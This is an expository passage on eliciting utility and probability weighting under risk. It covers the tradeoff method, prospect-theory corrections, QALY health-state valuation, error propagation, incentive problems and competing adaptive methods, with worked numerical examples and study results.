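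In the earlier example, the client named 219 as the certainty equivalent of a 50–50 gamble between 100 and 484, and the analyst recommended 230 for sure over the gamble. An analyst who knows that the client gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4 would give 219 a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5. After correcting all the utilities this way, the analyst would recommend the gamble. An analyst who used prospect theory as a decision rule would still recommend the sure amount.

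The recommendation assumes that the weight of 0.4 is an error the client would disown on reflection. That is plausible if the client accepts that an even chance should get a weight of 0.5 but is drawn to certainty when answering a questionnaire. It is less plausible if the client understands the odds and cares more about the worse outcome because of what it would be like to live with it. Rank-dependent weighting never leads such a client to choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. An analyst who removes the weighting replaces the client's attitude to risk with one the client may reject.

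Correcting only one distortion could also make people's decisions worse. For instance, if they respond too weakly to large payoffs, overweighting a small chance of a large gain may partly offset that error, and correcting only the overweighting would remove the offset.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker intended their corrections for cases in which the analyst cannot resolve inconsistencies by talking with the client. They based the corrections on the sizes of probability weighting and loss aversion reported in research on prospect theory, and in their experiment the corrections removed the discrepancies between the certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent methods. But typical values can be wrong for an individual. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that a probability of one half has a weight of about 0.42. Consider a client with square-root utility who does not weight probabilities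 and correctly names 256 for the gamble above. The correction would assign 256 a utility of 0.42 instead of 0.5, making the client's clearly concave utility look almost linear. Measuring the client's own sequence avoids this error but requires more questions.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues later examined how widely such corrections help. They asked 65 economics students in Murcia five kinds of question about health, in five sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, but improved on expected utility only when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, neither theory failed. Corrections may therefore matter most for the standard methods, which always include a sure outcome.

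### Utility without choices

If utility describes how much a person values outcomes, separately from how they weight probabilities, then utilities measured from gambles should match judgments that involve no risk. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker tested this in their 2007 experiment, in which certainty equivalents supported the role of probability weighting.

Researchers first measured a standard sequence of six steps for students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris. The sequence began at 5,000 French francs, the gauge outcomes were 1,000 and 2,000 francs, and the probability of the sequence outcome was 1/3. The students then compared improvements directly, without gambles. Starting from the first step of their own sequence, they stated the amount that would make the next improvement feel as large as the first, and continued from there. Of the 50 students, 47 gave usable answers.

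| Step | Average from gambles (francs) | Average from direct judgments (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first amounts are identical by construction. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker found no significant difference at any later step (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211), but the direct judgments were higher every time, by about 12% at the last step. Students' answers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest difference, though it did detect the larger discrepancy in the uncorrected certainty equivalents.

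The agreement may have arisen because the students used the same rule of thumb in both tasks. In a tradeoff question, people weigh each improvement against the same gauge difference, which is close to judging its size directly. But the corrected certainty equivalents also agreed, and they come from a different kind of question, so this explanation is less likely. The researchers also cite a similar result by Stalmeier and Bezembinder for time spent with migraine. This supports the idea that utility and weighting are separate, which the 2001 proposal requires, although people could still endorse their own weighting.

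### Correcting the values of health states

Health economists compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they produce. They multiply each year of life by a value for the patient's health, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Two common methods for finding these values give different results.

The standard gamble is a probability-equivalent question. Respondents say what chance of full health, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as living in an impaired state for sure. The time trade-off, which is unrelated to Wakker and Deneffe's method despite its name, involves no risk. Respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as, say, 20 years in the impaired state. Someone who answers 16 gives the state a value of 16/20, or 0.8.

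Loss aversion can inflate both time trade-off and standard gamble values if people take the impaired state as their reference point. Suppose that losses count double, that utility is linear in years and probabilities, and that a year in the impaired state is worth v, with full health worth 1 and death 0. In the time trade-off, a person who is indifferent between 20 years in the impaired state and 16 years in full health gains 1 − v in each of 16 years by moving to full health, but gives up 4 years worth v each. Indifference requires 16(1 − v) = 2 × 4v, so v is 2/3 instead of 0.8. In the standard gamble, a person who needs a 75% chance of full health to risk death gains 1 − v with probability 0.75 and loses v with probability 0.25. Indifference requires 0.75(1 − v) = 2 × 0.25v, so v is 0.6 instead of 0.75.

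Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, applied such corrections to each person separately. They asked 99 business students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and to value three impaired states by both methods. They then used the joined sequence to measure each student's utility for years gained or lost relative to living until 70, and further questions to measure probability weighting. Two students refused to give up any years. For the other 97, the median loss-aversion coefficient was 2.

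| Health state | Time trade-off, uncorrected | Standard gamble, uncorrected | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Most severe | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

All three differences between the methods were significant before the correction, but none were afterwards. The gaps shrank by more than two thirds, so they did not lose significance only because the estimates became less precise. When Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard formulas for utility and probability weighting, gaps of about 0.1 remained, which suggests that the flexibility of the nonparametric method mattered.

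The corrected values may still be wrong even though the two methods agree. The mildest state involved only slight problems with walking and usual activities, yet its corrected value implies that a year in it is worth about half a healthy year. The value used in the Netherlands was 0.876. The young, healthy sample explains part of the difference, but the correction increased the difference. The calculation also assumes that people treat the impaired state as their reference point in both tasks.

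Lipman, Attema and Versteegh later used the approach with 150 members of the Dutch public. They measured loss aversion with only the three linking questions, and utility for years with a separate method that did not involve gambles. They also showed respondents the values implied by their time trade-off answers and let them make changes, which comes close to asking whether they would take back the supposed errors.

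For a state with moderate problems in three areas of life, the average value was 0.80 at first and 0.76 after respondents reviewed their values. The correction gave 0.70 or 0.67, depending on the assumed reference point. For the worst state, which most people considered worse than death, respondents lowered the average from −0.68 to −0.72, while the two versions of the correction gave −0.94 and −3.41. Most of respondents' changes went in the direction the correction predicted, and this tendency was significant for four of the six states. But between 38% and 69% of respondents, depending on the state, did not change their value, and the researchers concluded that their formulas may correct too much.

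## Errors, biases and incentives: objections and replies

In the tradeoff method, each question after the first uses the previous answer. A mistake in one answer therefore carries over to later ones, and someone who expects to be paid can gain by exaggerating. The derivation also assumes that respondents keep using the same decision weight.

### Random error

Suppose the respondent with square-root utility misjudges the first question, answering 196 instead of 169, but answers the others perfectly. The sequence becomes 100, 196, 289, 400 and 529 instead of 100, 169, 256, 361 and 484. The square roots are 10, 14, 17, 20 and 23, so the mistake has raised the utility of every member after 100 by 1.

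If each answer contains an independent error of the same typical size in utility, the errors accumulate. The sum of nine such errors has nine times the variance of one, and so three times the standard deviation. Wakker and Deneffe therefore expected the error in the ninth value to be three times the error in the first.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, reached a different result by fixing both ends of the scale, as an analyst does when setting u(x0) = 0 and u(xn) = 1. In his model, the respondent makes the two gambles equally good only up to a random error with variance σ². An error in the value of a gamble requires a larger error in the outcome's utility to match it, because the outcome counts only with weight w(p). The true utility of xi then varies around the assigned value i/n with variance

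i(1 − i/n)σ²/w(p)².

The table compares the two kinds of error for a sequence of four steps, in units of σ²/w(p)².

| Outcome | Assigned utility | Variance with both ends fixed | Variance of the accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| x4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The accumulated error measures how far an amount lies from where a faultless respondent would have put it, whereas Blavatskyy's formula gives the error in the utilities assigned to the amounts the respondent actually gave. In the example, the sequence ends at 529 instead of 484, but the analyst can still give 529 a utility of 1. The amounts in between, 196, 289 and 400, are assigned utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but their true utilities are 0.31, 0.54 and 0.77. The middle of the sequence is therefore the least reliable part for drawing a utility curve.

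The formula also gives smaller errors for events with a larger decision weight. Doubling the weight from 0.4 to 0.8 would halve the standard deviation of every error. But a larger weight shortens the steps, so the analyst must move the gauge outcomes further apart to cover the same range. With a weight of 0.8, producing the original sequence would require gauge outcomes of 0 and 144. Since 144 lies inside the sequence, the ranks of the outcomes would change and the derivation would fail. Keeping the gauge outcomes below the sequence limits the weight to at most about 0.77 in this example.

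Repeating questions also reduces error. In *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity*, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011) measured each answer in a two-step sequence twice and averaged the two measurements, which halves the error variance if the errors are independent.

Blavatskyy proposed a procedure with a shorter chain of answers. The analyst asks two tradeoff questions to find x1 and x2, and then asks which probability of x2 makes a gamble between x2 and x0 as good as x1 for sure. That probability has a weight of one half. The analyst can use it instead of the usual probability of one half in chained certainty-equivalent questions that divide the intervals further, and can measure the rest of the weighting function with probability-equivalent questions. Dividing the utility scale into eight steps takes nine answers, compared with eight in an ordinary tradeoff sequence,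 but no outcome depends on a chain of eight answers.

If errors are equally large in all three kinds of question, Blavatskyy recommends this procedure for sequences of at least 11 steps when the weight of the tradeoff event is at most 1/3, at least 19 when it is at most 1/2, and at least 64 when it is at most 2/3. These thresholds are cautious because they come from a comparison with a similar procedure that begins with three tradeoff steps. By his formulas, the recommended procedure needs far fewer steps to outperform an unbroken tradeoff sequence. With eight steps and a weight of 1/2, for example, its expected sum of squared errors is about 34σ², compared with about 42σ² for the unbroken sequence.

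The calculation covers only random error. Two of the three kinds of question in the proposal include a sure outcome, which may shift the reference point and bias the answers. The experiments that Blavatskyy reviewed mostly used sequences of four to six steps, which have less error to remove.

### Errors shared by utility and weighting

Random error causes a further problem when researchers use the same sequence to measure both utility and probability weighting. In *Measuring covariation between preference parameters*, Vossmann and Weber (2005) simulated a procedure based on the tradeoff method, similar to those used in experiments at the time. They tested whether it could measure how risk aversion due to utility varies with risk aversion due to probability weighting, and found a strong systematic distortion in the measured relationship.

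The structure of the method suggests one source of such a distortion. For the respondent who mistakenly answered 196, the analyst assigns 289 a utility of 0.50, although its true utility is 0.54. The analyst then asks which probability of receiving 529 rather than 100 makes a gamble as good as 289 for certain. The respondent names a probability with a weight of 0.54, but the analyst records a weight of 0.50, so the respondent looks more pessimistic about probabilities than they are.

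The same mistake makes utility look too straight. The measured midpoint, 289, lies 44% of the way from 100 to 529, whereas the correct midpoint of the original sequence lies 41% of the way from 100 to 484. A mistake in the other direction would make the respondent look too optimistic and utility too curved. If people with identical preferences made such mistakes, those whose utility looked more curved would also look less pessimistic about probabilities. Researchers could avoid this by measuring two sequences independently and using one to describe utility and the other to find the weights.

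### Equal steps and other habits

A respondent can answer tradeoff questions with little thought by adding the same amount each time. Wakker and Deneffe found this pattern in 16 of 81 subjects, who may have had linear utility or may have used the pattern as a shortcut.

Twelve of the 16 also gave the expected value in every certainty-equivalent question, but this doesn't establish that their utility was linear. People with linear utility and no probability weighting would answer this way, but so would people who prefer doing arithmetic to consulting their preferences. An analyst could learn more by changing the gauge outcomes partway through. Halving the difference between them would halve the step for someone with linear utility, while someone who was just repeating the last increase would keep the same step.

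If some of the 16 subjects used a shortcut, average utility in the 1996 experiments was more curved than it appeared. But the shortcut is unlikely to explain the comparison between years and money, because the pattern was about equally common in both experiments (nine of 41 subjects for years and seven of 36 for money).

Respondents may pay too much attention to the event whose outcome they fill in, which is harmless only if that attention stays constant. Suppose it grows with the amounts, so that the event's weight rises from 0.40 in the first question to 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46 in the next three. The answers become 169, 248, 335 and 427. The steps in money are then 69, 79, 87 and 92 instead of 69, 87, 105 and 123, so this fairly small drift makes utility look much straighter than it is.

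### Incentives to exaggerate

The choices in the 1996 experiments were hypothetical. Blavatskyy cites evidence that real payments make choices less random, but notes that researchers who need large gains or want to study losses often avoid them. Payments also give subjects a reason to exaggerate, as Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström pointed out in a 2008 review of experiments on risk aversion.

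Suppose the experimenter plays one of the gambles for real. A subject who overstates x1 improves a gamble in both questions, because x1 is a prize in (x1, p; r) in the first question and in (x1, p; R) in the second.

Some patterns of overstatement are harmless. If an honest answer adds s to utility and exaggeration in question i adds a further eᵢ, the step is s + eᵢ, so the steps stay equal if eᵢ is the same in every question. The next table shows how overstatement changes the answers of the respondent with square-root utility.

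| Overstatement | Answers | Steps in utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169, 256, 361, 484 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 27 in the first answer only | 196, 289, 400, 529 | 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same utility each time | 196, 324, 484, 676 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 50 each time | 219, 367, 541, 739 | 4.8, 4.4, 4.1, 3.9 |
| 21% each time | 204, 362, 587, 897 | 4.3, 4.7, 5.2, 5.7 |

Adding a fixed sum makes this person's utility look less curved than it is, and adding a fixed percentage makes it look more curved. A fixed sum would not distort the result if utility were linear, nor would a fixed percentage if utility were logarithmic.

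However, a strategic subject is unlikely to exaggerate evenly. Each answer affects all the questions after it, so the incentive to exaggerate is strongest at the start. The early steps would then be too long, and utility would look too straight or even convex.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker acknowledged that chained questions can reward untruthful answers. They inferred each indifference from a series of choices, which makes the link between questions harder to notice than it would be if subjects stated amounts. One person in each session of about 11 played a randomly selected choice for real, and the others received €5. At the end, the experimenters asked subjects how they had made their choices and whether they had any special reason for choosing the left or the right option more often.

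The sequence started at €60, and the median answers were €92.25 and €123. The two steps, €32.25 and €30.75, did not differ significantly from the equal steps that linear utility implies. Exaggerating only the first answer would have made the first step longer than the second, but concave utility would have made it shorter, so the amounts alone cannot rule out that both effects were present.

Johnson and colleagues (2021) offered a more complete solution in *Prince: An Improved Method for Measuring Incentivized Preferences*. Before asking any questions, the experimenter selects the choice that will count and gives it to the subject in a sealed envelope. The subject's answers then serve as instructions for that choice. Exaggerating cannot improve the options in the envelope, and it may lead the experimenter to select an option the subject does not want.

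### Whether decision weights are stable

Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory treat probability weighting as a stable feature of a person's preferences. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) attribute much of it to the difficulty of comparing the options.

In a common version of the certainty-equivalent method, people compare a gamble with a list of sure amounts. According to Shubatt and Yang, people who find these comparisons difficult value the gamble too close to the middle of the list. They overvalue a gamble with a small chance of winning and undervalue one with a large chance, which looks like the usual pattern of probability weighting. The distortion disappears as the probability approaches 0 or 1, because the gamble becomes almost as easy to value as a sure amount.

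The explanation predicts the opposite pattern when people value a sure amount by naming a winning probability. Shubatt and Yang confirmed this in an experiment in which people who gave these probability equivalents appeared to underweight small probabilities and overweight large ones. A single stable weighting function cannot produce both patterns.

In their model, difficulty makes direct choices between two options noisy but does not bias them. When subjects repeated choices, they were 15 percentage points more likely to be inconsistent on the hardest tradeoffs than on the easiest. If this also holds for tradeoff questions, an analyst who uses direct choices should get sequences that are quite noisy but evenly spaced on average. Comparing two gambles avoids the sure amounts that cause trouble in the standard methods, but it still requires people to balance an advantage under one event against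 a disadvantage under the other.

The questions may get harder along the sequence, depending on what makes gambles difficult to compare. In the running example, the first question compares a gamble between 169 and 0 with one between 100 and 4, and the fourth compares a gamble between 484 and 0 with one between 361 and 4. The gap between the larger prizes grows from 69 to 123 in money but stays the same in utility. If difficulty depends on the gap in money, later answers should be noisier, contrary to the assumption of equal errors, but if it depends on the gap in utility, it should stay about the same.

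Lists of amounts could cause a bias even in tradeoff questions, so direct choices would be safer. If the respondent chooses every answer from a list that runs from 100 to 600, a pull towards the middle, 350, would raise the early answers and lower the last ones, making utility look too straight. The 1996 questionnaires also used a fixed range, from 100 to 1,000 in the experiment on money, and asked subjects to consider all the amounts in it before naming the one at which their preference switched.

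The explanation does not fit all the evidence from direct choices. Abdellaoui's 2000 experiment used a series of choices to find probability equivalents, and subjects still overweighted small probabilities. Van de Kuilen and Wakker used a similar technique and found that subjects mostly underweighted both small and moderate probabilities. A series of choices may share some of the problems of a list, but it should not produce such different patterns if difficulty is the only cause of apparent weighting.

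### Competing methods

Researchers can shorten the measurement by assuming a formula for utility. In *A Tractable Method to Measure Utility and Loss Aversion under Prospect Theory* (2008), Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used certainty equivalents of gambles with the same probability and estimated that probability's decision weight along with utility. For gains, two answers can be enough. Suppose the respondent finds 219 as good as a 50–50 gamble between 484 and 100, and 16 as good as one between 100 and 0. If utility is a power function, only an exponent of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 fit both answers.

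The experiment reproduced the main findings of prospect theory, and the measured utility did not depend on the probability used. The questions are easier than tradeoff questions and need no chaining. But the estimated weight depends on the assumed formula, and every question includes a sure amount.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker designed their midweight method to measure probability weighting with as few questions about utility as possible. Like Blavatskyy's procedure, it begins with two tradeoff answers, which give outcomes x0, x1 and x2 that are equally spaced in utility, and then finds the probability that has a weight of one half. The analyst can also find the midpoint between any two weights, w(a) and w(a + d), by finding the probability q that makes (x2, q; x0) as good as a gamble that gives x2 with probability a, x1 with probability d and x0 otherwise. Switching from this gamble to (x2,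 q; x0) moves part of the weight on x1 up to x2 and the rest down to x0. Because x1 is halfway between x0 and x2 in utility, the two parts must be equal, so w(q) lies halfway between w(a) and w(a + d). The utility sequence is short, but errors in it still affect all the weights.

Adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues measured the weighting functions of 71 subjects in Paris by asking them to choose between sure amounts and gambles on €120 or €10. Their procedure keeps an upper and a lower bound on the weighting function and stops when the two are close enough everywhere. Running it twice would take 21 choices on average, compared with 25 for a single measurement by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. However, the adaptive procedure assumes that utility is linear over these amounts,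 whereas the tradeoff method measures utility.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, measure utility itself, using each answer to rule out some of the possible utility functions. For utility made up of straight segments, they prove that the estimate approaches the true function at a guaranteed rate if the respondent follows expected utility and makes no errors. The guarantee does not apply if the respondent weights probabilities. In the running example, more questions would then give a more precise estimate of the midpoint, but it would still be wrong, at 219.

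In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend this approach to prospect theory, measuring utility and both weighting functions. They assume that utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, an assumption the tradeoff method can test. Their questions compare gambles with sure outcomes, and they tested the procedure on simulated answers.

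| Method | What it measures | Main assumptions | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff sequence | Utility | Constant decision weight | One per step |
| Blavatskyy's procedure | Utility, then weighting | Stable weighting and no shift in the reference point | One more than a tradeoff sequence for utility |
| 2008 method | Utility and one decision weight | Power utility | At least two for gains |
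| Midweight method | Weighting | Stable weighting | Two for utility, then one per weight |
| Bertani and colleagues | Weighting | Linear utility | About 10 choices |
| Wei and colleagues | Utility | Expected utility, no errors | Depends on the precision wanted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Utility and weighting | Prospect theory with utility of the usual shape, consistent answers | Depends on the precision wanted |

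The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable, because finding one indifference can take several choices. Van de Kuilen and Wakker used five choices per indifference, and at that rate a four-step tradeoff sequence would take 20 choices.

Adaptive methods avoid the chain of outcomes but can be just as sensitive to mistakes. If each answer permanently rules out some utility functions, one wrong answer can rule out the correct function. Bertani and colleagues therefore suggest asking extra questions to check the bounds and, if the answers conflict, choosing a function that contradicts as few of them as possible. Wei and colleagues describe other methods that allow for error, including Bayesian ones that make a function less probable after a conflicting answer instead of excluding it. An analyst could also allow for error in tradeoff answers by estimating the whole sequence together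 with the size of the errors, instead of treating each answer as exact.
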